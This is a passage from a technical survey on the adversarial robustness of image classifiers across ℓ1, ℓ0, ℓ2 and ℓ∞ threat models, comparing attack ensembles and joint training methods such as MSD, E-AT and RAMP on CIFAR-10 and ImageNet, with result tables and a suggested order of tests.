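| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | ℓ∞ | 81.18% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang, 2020 | ℓ∞ | 59.63% | 7.6% |
| Madaan and colleagues, 2021 | several norms | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, 2020, average loss | several norms | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, 2020, steepest-descent version | several norms | 53.0% | 46.5% |

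The two large drops occurred in networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which had appeared to gain ℓ1 robustness without being trained for it. Croce and Hein had to retrain the network of Kim and colleagues from published code, so the first row compares two versions of it. The networks trained against several norms lost only 3 to 7.2 points.

### Limits on the number of pixels

An ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change up to k pixels to any colour. Gradients alone cannot choose the pixels, because the number of changed pixels can only be a whole number. Sparse-RS uses random search and needs only the network's output scores. It recolours k randomly chosen pixels, then repeatedly swaps a few of them for others, keeping each swap that brings the image closer to misclassification. Sparse PGD uses gradient steps to adjust both a mask, which marks the chosen pixels, and a separate set of colour changes.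 It then keeps only the k pixels with the highest mask values.

Minimum-norm attacks don't require choosing k or a radius in advance. Scionis and colleagues converted APGD into such an attack. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the gap between logits by the dual norm of the gap's gradient, which for ℓ1 is the largest absolute entry. If the gap is 2 and the largest absolute entry is 0.5, the search starts with a radius of 4. The attack then shrinks the radius after each success and increases it after each failure.

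With 12,000 passes per image, the ℓ1 ensemble described earlier matched or beat ℓ1-AutoAttack at the standard radius on 20 of 30 public models. The ℓ0 ensemble used most of its passes on σ-zero, a gradient-based attack that minimises the number of changed values. All the attacks in these ensembles use gradients, so they cannot replace the Square Attack or Sparse-RS when gradients may be masked.

For ℓ0 attacks, Scionis and colleagues report an index instead of accuracy at a fixed number of changed pixels. The index is the area under a model's curve of accuracy against radius, divided by the area for a hypothetical best model. For each image, this hypothetical model is assigned the largest distance found for any model in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, eleven ℓ∞-trained models scored between 23.5 and 41.2 out of 100, and four ℓ2-trained models scored between 35.8 and 50.1. An ℓ1-trained model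 scored 63.4, and two models trained against changes to as many as 120 pixels scored 56.8 and 72.2. ℓ∞ training gives the least protection here too, but the comparison has no undefended model, so we cannot tell whether ℓ∞ training makes photograph classifiers more vulnerable to sparse changes, as it did on MNIST.

### The weakness beyond MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. It classified 71.0% of 1,000 test images correctly under ℓ∞ attack. When the attacker could also use ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255 (about 7.84 on a scale from 0 to 1), union accuracy was 16.4%. An ordinary network scored 0% under either attack, so ℓ∞ training gave some protection against ℓ1 changes, whereas the MNIST model did no better than an undefended one. A network trained on ℓ1 changes scored 66.2% under ℓ1 attack and had a union accuracy of 53.1%, so adding the second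 type of attack lowered its accuracy much less than it did for the ℓ∞-trained network.

The cause also differs from that on MNIST, where label-only attacks found errors that gradient-based attacks missed. On an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, the label-only Pointwise Attack left accuracy at 57.6% at a radius of 12, while ℓ1-APGD, which uses gradients, reduced it to 8.0%. The network's gradients lead quickly to sparse adversarial examples.

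Measurements from 2026 confirm this on newer models. Each model has two figures, one from AutoAttack and one from the 12,000-pass ensembles of Scionis and colleagues. The next table uses the lower figure for each model and gives the range within each group. The radii are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255, 3 and 40 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Models | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
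| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 11 | 51.0–67.8% | 58.3–70.3% | 4.4–15.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4 | 29.6–44.0% | 70.3–77.1% | 26.2–43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.9–7.4% | 0.0–0.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, stronger half | 5 | 46.0–53.9% | 15.5–31.3% | 32.0–40.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, weaker half | 5 | 27.2–45.2% | 1.0–4.8% | 1.7–8.1% |

(The first row leaves out a twelfth ℓ∞-trained model, which scored 0% in all three norms.)

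The eleven ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models average about 61% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 9.5% against ℓ1 attacks. Improvements in ℓ∞ accuracy have not closed this gap. The two models that tie for the highest ℓ∞ accuracy, 67.8%, reach only 9.5% and 10.4% under ℓ1, while the best model under ℓ1, at 15.4%, has one of the lowest ℓ∞ accuracies. On ImageNet, five models lose nearly all their accuracy under ℓ1 and five keep 32% or more, although all ten were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Differences in architecture, training data or training method might explain this split, but these measurements do not separate their effects.

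The ℓ0-trained models fail almost completely under ℓ1 attacks, although both norms are used to represent sparse changes. An ℓ1 budget of 12 also allows an attack to change all 3,072 values by about 1/255, and training against a few large changes does not protect a model from many small ones. A test under one norm therefore cannot replace a test under the other.

### An automated audit that needs care

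*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an automated test of ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms. This figure is hard to use because the test's only ℓ1 attack is the elastic-net attack, which often misses many errors. The paper also does not state which radii produced the gap, although the configuration lists ℓ1 radii of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.3.

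The paper also defines its 23.5-point figure in two ways. In the abstract, it is the gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy in the worst norm. The ten models average 63.6% in ℓ∞, so a 23.5-point drop would leave about 40%, far above the 4.4–15.4% that the stronger attacks left at a radius of 12. Talluri finds ℓ1 to be the weakest norm for every model, which agrees with the other CIFAR-10 evidence, but the 23.5 points should not serve as an estimate of how weak the models are.

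### Choosing comparable radii

An ℓ∞-trained model can appear robust or fragile under ℓ1 attacks, depending on the radius. An ℓ1 ball of radius 8/255 lies inside the ℓ∞ ball used in training, so the model is at least as robust to ℓ1 attacks of that size as to the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained against. At much larger ℓ1 radii, Croce and Hein measured one ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy as 16.0% at a radius of 8 and 4.9% at 12. A claim that a model "fails under ℓ1" is therefore incomplete without the radius and a reason for choosing it.

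Most papers take their radii from earlier ones. Croce and Hein, for example, chose a radius of 12 to be close to the value Maini and colleagues used. Reusing radii makes results comparable within a norm but not across norms, where comparisons can be misleading. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models do far better under ℓ2 than under ℓ1, while all ten ImageNet models do worse under ℓ2 than under ℓ1.

The radii probably account for much of this reversal. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. To allow the same typical change per value, the ℓ2 radius would have to grow sevenfold (the square root of 49), and the conventional radius comes close, growing sixfold from 0.5 to 3. The ℓ1 radius would have to grow 49-fold, from 12 to 588, but the conventional radius grows only to 40. The ImageNet test is therefore much easier in ℓ1, and the 32–41%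 that five models keep there does not mean that the weakness is smaller on large photographs.

A better way to match radii is by difficulty, which means training one specialist model per norm and picking radii at which the specialists do about equally well. The CIFAR-10 radii of Tramèr and Boneh come close to this, with 71.0% accuracy for the ℓ∞ specialist and 66.2% for the ℓ1 specialist. If the radii are already fixed, dividing a model's accuracy by the specialist's gives a similar correction. At an ℓ1 radius of 8, the ℓ∞-trained network keeps 16.0% accuracy and the ℓ1 specialist 70.6%, a ratio of 23%. At 12, the figures are 4.9% and 60.3%, a ratio of 8%. The network is much weaker than the specialist at both radii, but the ratio still depends on the radius. The correction also depends on how good the specialist is, and ℓ1 training has received less attention than ℓ∞ training.

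Even when the difficulty is matched, an attack may change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 budget of 12 can turn four pixels from black to white. This seems unlikely to change what most pictures show, but only a test with people can confirm it. A curve of accuracy against radius should mark where the original labels start to be wrong.

### An order of tests and a model report

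Cheap tests should come first, since one clear failure may answer the question.

1. Run standard AutoAttack in the trained norm and radius, to confirm that the model performs as its developers claim.
2. Run ℓ1-APGD for 100 steps at a radius fixed beforehand. If accuracy is already close to zero, stronger attacks can only confirm the failure.
3. Run the full ℓ1-AutoAttack, and compare its Square Attack with its gradient-based attacks to check for masked gradients.
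4. Run minimum-norm attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ0 to obtain the curves. The elastic-net attack is a useful extra member of the ℓ1 group.
5. Limit the number of pixels, using one attack with gradients (sparse PGD) and one without (Sparse-RS). State whether the limit counts pixels or single colour values, since 120 pixels contain 360 values.
6. Use the same images throughout, and calculate union accuracy image by image.
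7. Show a sample of the successful images to people who do not know the original labels.

The report below applies this scheme to an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019. The figures come from Croce and Hein and from Scionis and colleagues. The blanks mark what a complete test would still need.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 88.7% |
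| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 51.0% (AutoAttack) |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 58.6% (minimum-norm ensemble) |
| ℓ1, radius 8 | 16.0% (ℓ1-AutoAttack) |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 4.9% and 4.7% (two separate evaluations) |
| ℓ1, radius 12, without gradients | 28.0% (Square Attack) |
| ℓ0 | index of 24.7 out of 100; accuracy at a fixed number of pixels missing |
| Union of ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12 | not calculated, but at most 4.7% |
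| Test images | 1,000 in each evaluation |
| Labels checked by people | no |

With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about ±3 percentage points for the ℓ∞ result and ±1.3 for the ℓ1 result at radius 12. These errors are too small to explain the 46-point gap between the two results.

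## Training against several norms at once

Since ℓ∞ training leaves a network weak against sparse changes, the obvious remedy is to train it on several kinds of change. Combining separately trained networks is unreliable because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. A single network therefore has to learn to resist every kind.

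### One objective for several sets

The min-max objective needs only one alteration. Let S₁, S₂ and S∞ be balls in the three norms, each with its own radius. The attacker may now use any change in their union:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S∞ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The highest loss in the union is the highest of the three maximum losses, so the trainer can attack within each ball separately and compare the results. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy runs one attack per norm on each image and trains on the altered image with the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy runs the same attacks but trains on all the altered images.

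The two strategies can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has a loss of 0.2 under ℓ∞ attack and 1.6 under ℓ1 attack, while network B has a loss of 1.0 under both. A is better under the avg strategy because its average loss is 0.9, but B is better under the max strategy because its highest loss is 1.0. The max strategy is closer to what union accuracy measures, but it trains on only the highest-loss altered version of each image. When two altered versions have nearly equal losses, a training step computed from one can raise the loss on the other, as in the earlier example of tied changes.

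Both strategies take more computation as the number of norms grows. With 10-step attacks in three norms, each update requires 30 attack gradients per image instead of 10, so training takes about three times as long as it does against one norm.

### First results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255. Union accuracy was 61.1% with the max strategy, 59.4% with the avg strategy, and 53.1% for the network they trained on ℓ1 changes alone.

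The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 specialists, with 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy in their own norms, also provide a benchmark for joint training. A single network that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and it would reach that only if every image that failed under ℓ∞ also failed under ℓ1. The max network falls 5.1 points short of this ceiling, though better specialists would raise it.

If the two kinds of failure were independent, a network that matched both specialists would have a union accuracy of 47%. The max network does much better because its failures overlap. Tramèr and Boneh found that for most images their networks resisted either every kind of change or none, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly regardless of the norm.

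Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

On MNIST, joint training over ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 reached a union accuracy of only about 50%, although results from the three networks trained on one norm each imply an upper limit of 71.8%. Gradient masking explains part of the gap. The jointly trained networks learned the same threshold filters as the ℓ∞-trained network, so the training attacks found low losses in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and provided little signal for further improvement. Attacks that use only the predicted label exposed the remaining errors.

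The max strategy thus minimises the worst loss its attacks can find, which may be far below the true worst loss. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which they expect to require a lot of computation, or extending certified training to several norms, which they expect to give weak bounds.

### Choosing a norm at every attack step

The max strategy runs each attack to the end before comparing them, so no attack can use the room that the other balls offer. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which compares the norms at every step:

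1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take three trial steps from that image, one in the steepest direction for each norm, and project each result onto the ball for its own norm.
3. Compute the loss at the three results and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from the new image.

Suppose the trial steps give losses of 1.2 for ℓ∞, 1.0 for ℓ2 and 1.3 for ℓ1. The attack keeps the ℓ1 result because its loss is highest, but it may choose ℓ∞ at the next step. The final change always lies inside at least one of the balls.

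Switching norms can undo earlier progress. If the attack has moved all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Projecting it onto an ℓ1 ball of radius 12 shrinks each movement to about 1/255. The attack switches only if the result has the highest loss of the three candidates.

Maini and colleagues compared the three strategies on 1,000 test images per dataset, with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

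| Accuracy | MNIST, max | MNIST, avg | MNIST, MSD | CIFAR-10, max | CIFAR-10, avg | CIFAR-10, MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 81.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 65.2% | 62.7% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2 | 61.9% | 60.1% | 67.9% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 65.0% | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Union | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

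MSD had the highest union accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while max beat avg on MNIST and lost to it on CIFAR-10. MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over training settings for MNIST, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only a tenth of max runs exceeded 40%. To get reasonable results on MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to give max more restarts of its ℓ1 attack and enlarge the ℓ1 radius for avg from 10 to 12. With MSD, they could correct an imbalance between norms by changing the step sizes.

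The MNIST networks trained with MSD had fewer threshold filters, and label-only attacks did less damage to them. This supports Tramèr and Boneh's explanation of the earlier failure.

MSD's advantage over max may be smaller than it appears in the table. Tramèr and Boneh had already reached about 50% on MNIST at the same radii, so MSD's lead over the best earlier joint training is closer to 8 points than 16, although the two teams used different sets of attacks. The 47.0% on CIFAR-10 is also slightly too high, because ℓ1-AutoAttack later reduced this network's accuracy under ℓ1 alone to 46.5%.

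### Choosing one norm at random

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that norm. It takes about as much compute as training against a single norm.

When SAT picks each norm with equal probability, its average update over many batches points in the same direction as the avg update. SAT is in effect a noisier version of avg that needs about a third of the computation. It shares avg's weakness of giving no extra weight to the hardest norm.

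### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, reduced the computation in another way. Their extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) omits the ℓ2 attack because they expected robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes to largely cover the norms between them.

The linear classifier described earlier shows why. Suppose it gives an image a score of 1 and resists every ℓ1 change of size 12. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget on the largest weight, so that weight must be below 1/12, or 0.083. If the classifier also resists every ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the absolute weights must add up to less than 255/8, or 31.9. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so it is below 2.66. The ℓ2 length of the weights is then below 1.63, and an ℓ2 change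 must be larger than 1/1.63, or about 0.61, to make the score negative. In general, the protected ℓ2 radius is about √(ε₁ε∞). The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so a linear classifier needs no ℓ2 training at all. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178 for the protected radius, slightly more than their own formula gives.)

The argument depends on the classifier being linear. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has a radius of only 0.22, smaller than the usual test requires. But a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if it resists two changes, it also resists every weighted average of them, such as half of one plus half of the other. These averages form the convex hull of the two balls, which contains the larger ℓ2 ball needed for the test.

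Deep networks are only piecewise linear, so the linear argument needs to be tested on them. Croce and Hein trained versions of one network with different pairs of radii, from ε∞ = 16/255 and ε₁ = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 24, keeping √(ε₁ε∞) at about 0.62. The networks had similar ℓ2 robustness curves, even though the ℓ2 balls that fit inside the unions had radii from 0.13 to 0.44. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier attacked their max network with mixtures of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, which together make up the convex hull. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% under the union and 58.0% under the mixtures. The linear argument is therefore a good approximation for these networks, but not exact.

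For each batch, E-AT runs either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack. Choosing between them with equal probability works well when training from scratch. For fine-tuning, Croce and Hein choose each norm with probability proportional to its error rate on recent training batches. If an ℓ∞-trained network has an error rate of 92% under the ℓ1 attack and 52% under the ℓ∞ attack, it is trained on ℓ1 examples with probability 92/(92 + 52), or 64%. As the ℓ1 error falls, the choice becomes more even.

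### A comparison under equal conditions

Croce and Hein compared all five methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network, the same radii (8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1) and the same two evaluation attacks, the APGD attacks from AutoAttack. They trained networks from scratch and also fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network for three epochs. The average column gives the mean accuracy over the three norms.

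| Method | Seconds per epoch | From scratch, unaltered images | From scratch, average | From scratch, union | Fine-tuned, unaltered images | Fine-tuned, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only (no fine-tuning) | 151 | 84.0% | 38.0% | 6.3% | 83.7% | 7.7% |
| SAT | 161 | 83.9% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| Avg | 479 | 84.6% | 53.8% | 40.1% | 84.2% | 40.6% |
| Max | 466 | 80.4% | 53.4% | 44.0% | 82.2% | 42.2% |
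| MSD | 306 | 81.1% | 53.4% | 43.9% | 82.2% | 42.6% |
| E-AT | 160 | 81.9% | 54.2% | 42.4% | 82.7% | 42.2% |

All five methods raise union accuracy by more than 30 points over ℓ∞ training, and they differ from one another by at most about 4 points. SAT and avg are nearly equal, as expected from their shared objective. Max and MSD have the highest union accuracy when trained from scratch, but their accuracy on unaltered images is about 3 points lower than with ℓ∞ training. After fine-tuning, E-AT matches max with about a third of the compute per epoch.

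The ranking by average accuracy is different, with SAT and E-AT tied for first and max and MSD last. At these radii, ℓ∞ is the hardest norm for the networks trained on several norms. Max training reaches 45.7% under ℓ∞ and 48.6% under ℓ1, whereas SAT reaches 40.7% and 54.0%. SAT's higher ℓ1 accuracy raises its average but doesn't help on images that already fail under ℓ∞.

Max does as well as MSD here, although it trailed by 12 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Maini and colleagues, probably because training here used a better ℓ1 attack. The number of attack steps matters too. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying $\ell_{\infty}$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, note that MSD originally used 50 steps and took about ten times as long to train as fast single-norm methods. They report that with only 5 steps, its training time and union accuracy are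 close to those of ordinary PGD training.

### Fine-tuning large networks

Fine-tuning makes it practical to use networks that would take a lot of compute to train jointly from scratch. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a large ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-70-16, with E-AT for three epochs. On 1,000 test images, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by about a sixth, from 65.6% to 54.3%.

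On ImageNet, one epoch produced some joint robustness at radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. (The ℓ2 radius here equals √(ε₁ε∞).) An ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's union accuracy rose from 0% to 21.7%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.9% to 58.0%. SAT reached 19.4% union accuracy from the same starting point. For XCiT-S, a vision transformer, union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%.

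The best network to fine-tune depends on which norm is hardest at the chosen radii. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained networks had the highest union accuracy after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, ℓ1 was the hardest norm, and an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some ℓ1 robustness, reached 23.1% union accuracy. Fine-tuning an ordinary network was not competitive.

### RAMP

An ℓ∞-trained network can lose much of its ℓ∞ robustness in a single epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, designed a method to limit this loss. They first identify the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which at the usual CIFAR-10 radii are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Each update then has three steps:

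1. Attack every image in the batch once under ℓ∞ and once under ℓ1.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on whichever altered image has the higher loss, as in the max strategy.
3. For images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack, add a penalty for the difference between its predictions on the two altered versions.

Jiang and Singh call the penalty logit pairing and measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the ℓ∞ version of an image and 0.4 on the ℓ1 version. The cross-entropy on the ℓ1 version is 0.92 and the divergence is 0.18. With a penalty weight of 2, their setting for training from scratch, the total loss is 1.28. Reducing the divergence makes the two predictions more alike, so robustness in one norm is more likely to carry over to the other.

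RAMP also uses ordinary training to recover accuracy on unaltered images. In each epoch, it makes two copies of the network and trains one on unaltered images and the other on adversarially altered ones. It then compares the changes in their parameters layer by layer. If the cosine of the angle between the two changes is positive, RAMP multiplies the ordinary change by that cosine and averages the result with the adversarial change. Otherwise, it drops the ordinary change for that layer.

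For example, ordinary training might change two parameters by (0.3, 0.1) and adversarial training might change them by (0.2, −0.1). The cosine between these changes is 0.71, so RAMP multiplies the ordinary change by 0.71, which reduces it to (0.21, 0.07). With equal weights, the combined update is about (0.21, −0.01). Jiang and Singh call this gradient projection. Used alone with ℓ∞ training, it raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 47.4% to 48.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 84.5%.

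Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% with 81.2% on unaltered images. A smaller penalty gave 44.0% and 82.1%. Jiang and Singh used the same network design and radii as Croce and Hein but evaluated RAMP with AutoAttack, which is at least as strong as its two APGD attacks alone. They copied the figures for the other methods from Croce and Hein. By these figures, RAMP leads max by 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. RAMP's computation falls between that of E-AT and max, since it runs two attacks per image and adds an epoch of ordinary training, which takes little computation.

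RAMP's gains over E-AT are larger in fine-tuning. On five large CIFAR-10 networks, it raised union accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 points, and the best network reached 53.3%. On ImageNet, it reached 20.9% with the ResNet-50, compared with 17.8% for E-AT in the same tests, and 29.1% with XCiT-S, compared with 23.4%. But Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% and 26.7% for E-AT on these networks. Against those figures, RAMP is 2.4 points better on XCiT-S but 0.8 points worse on the ResNet-50, where its accuracy on unaltered images is also lower (55.6% against 58.0%). The evaluations were not identical, so this comparison is approximate.

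Jiang and Singh also criticise E-AT for not adapting to other radii. When they raised the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1.5 and trained from scratch, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 25.5%, max 35.6% and RAMP 37.1%. But Croce and Hein recommend omitting ℓ2 examples only when the ℓ2 radius is below the protected radius, which is about 0.61 here. E-AT's low accuracy at 1.5 supports that condition and shows how much accuracy a trainer can lose by ignoring it.

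### Adding noise to ℓ∞ training

Patil and colleagues kept ordinary ℓ∞ training and added random noise to the network's input. Their method, Shaped Noise Augmented Processing (SNAP), fixes the total amount of noise and gives more of it to the pixels that ℓ2 attacks change most. SNAP updates this distribution every ten epochs, and training takes only about 10% longer than ordinary ℓ∞ training. To make a prediction, the network averages over many draws of noise.

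They also suggest why noise might be enough. In an ordinarily trained network, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations spread over nearly all of about 3,000 directions. After ℓ∞ training, perturbations in all three norms lay mostly within the same 250 directions. If the perturbations point in similar directions, noise added during ℓ∞ training may also cover some of those in the other two norms.

SNAP raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 to 20 points for four kinds of ℓ∞ training. These figures need caution because Patil and colleagues probably used weaker attacks than Croce and Hein. The ℓ∞-trained networks had union accuracies of about 15–20% before SNAP, whereas Croce and Hein measured 6.3% for a comparable network at nearly the same radii. RobustBench also excludes defences that use random noise, as SNAP does.

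### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training against dozens of attacks makes the choice of which to run more important. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treated it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines without knowing which pays best. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), fine-tunes a robust network against 21 attacks, three of them in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. It runs one attack per update and scores each attack on three things:

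- how quickly the loss under that attack has fallen in recent updates;
- how the losses under other attacks changed while training used it;
- how rarely training has used it so far.

The last part of the score is a bonus for attacks that have been used less often, which keeps them from being dropped from training. After 1,000 updates, an attack used 10 times receives a bonus of 1.18, and one used 100 times receives 0.37. CAS then draws the next attack at random, with higher-scoring attacks more likely to be drawn.

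On CIFAR-10, CAS reached an average robust accuracy of 51.8% when the norm attacks and the other 18 attacks were weighted equally. E-AT reached 51.5% and SAT 51.4%, and results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. On the three norms alone, CAS averaged 52.9%, below SAT's 53.8%. Its clearest gain was on unaltered images, where it reached 85.3% and SAT reached 84.6%. CAS took about 2,400 seconds, compared with 47,000 for the avg strategy, but SAT and E-AT were just as fast. The saving therefore comes from running one attack per update, and the bandit scores add little to it. The main comparison gives only averages, so we can't tell from it whether CAS improves union accuracy.

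Other teams keep an existing multi-norm method and change another part of training. Jin and colleagues added their penalty on correlations between weights to RAMP and report the highest union accuracy to date at two sets of radii. The first set reduces the ℓ∞ radius to 2/255 and the second raises the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, so neither result is comparable with the 44.6% above. When Jiang and Singh trained RAMP alone from scratch, it reached 59.1% at the first set and 37.1% at the second.

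Yan and colleagues pick one norm per batch, run APGD in that norm, and let the trainer choose the optimiser. One option is Muon, a newer optimiser that rebalances each layer's update so that a few directions do not dominate it. The optimiser comparison described earlier covers accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, which can't be used to infer union accuracy.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) changes the network itself to a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to specialised parts of the network. It obtains these experts from a curve through the space of possible parameters. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it reached 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD. Gains of 3 to 4 points are large for this field, but the CIFAR-100 network still fails on more than four in five images when the attacker can choose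 the norm.

Some papers use "union" for a different measure. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack. A network with 50% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 70% under ℓ2 would score 60% on this measure, though its true union accuracy could not exceed 50%. The average also leaves out ℓ1.

### From scratch, by fine-tuning, or one norm

For most trainers, the best choice is to fine-tune a robust network on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ examples, even if they have to train that network first. At the speeds Croce and Hein measured, 80 epochs of ℓ∞ training take about 3.4 hours on the 18-layer network, and three epochs of E-AT add 8 minutes and bring union accuracy to about 42%. Training with the max strategy for 80 epochs would reach 44% but take more than 10 hours. Fine-tuning with MSD is a reasonable middle course, reaching 42.6% for an extra 15 minutes.

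Training from scratch makes sense when those last one or two points justify three times the computation, or when no robust network exists for the data. Either way, training should include ℓ2 examples if the ℓ2 radius exceeds √(ε₁ε∞). On data like MNIST, where thresholds can mask a network's gradients, the trainer also needs to check progress with label-only attacks, since the training loss can be low while the network remains vulnerable.

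Training against one norm makes sense only if the attacker is limited to that norm, or if the aim is to compare methods within it. Joint training lowered the WideResNet-70-16's ℓ∞ accuracy by more than 11 points, which would bring no benefit if sparse changes were impossible. If only sparse changes matter, three epochs of ℓ1 fine-tuning raise the same network's ℓ1 accuracy to 70.2%, compared with 58.3% after E-AT, but lower its ℓ∞ accuracy to 33.9%.

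Later updates to a jointly trained network should keep using both norms. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ1-trained network on ℓ∞ examples alone, and its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4% in three epochs.

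## Changes that no single norm describes

Joint training over three norms prepares a network only for changes that are small in at least one of them. Many changes that leave an image's label obvious are large in all three. For example, if a handwritten digit moves slightly to one side, people still read the same digit, but many pixels along its strokes change.

Suppose an MNIST image shows a 1 as a vertical white bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the bar 2 pixels to the right turns 40 white pixels black and 40 black pixels white. This change has an ℓ1 size of 80, an ℓ2 size of 8.9 and an ℓ∞ size of 1. Tramèr and Boneh trained at radii of 10, 2 and 0.3. The 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's comparison are 19.9 apart in ℓ1 and 3.21 apart in ℓ2, much closer than the moved 1 is to the original. Balls large enough to contain the shift would therefore also contain changes that turn one digit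 into another.

A norm compares pixels at the same position in two images, so a displaced edge counts as a large change in brightness. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that images can look alike even when they are far apart in a norm, although images close together in a norm do look alike.

### Trying every shift and rotation

Engstrom and colleagues rotate an image by up to 30 degrees around its centre and then shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

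(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts. With an angle of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 and 0, the point (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5.0). Most new positions fall between pixels, so the method interpolates between neighbouring values. It fills any empty space with black.

A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances, so a tester can cover the whole range with a grid and needs no gradients. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 values for each shift, or 775 versions of every image. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies all 775 correctly. A transformation between two grid points could still cause an error, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

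| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
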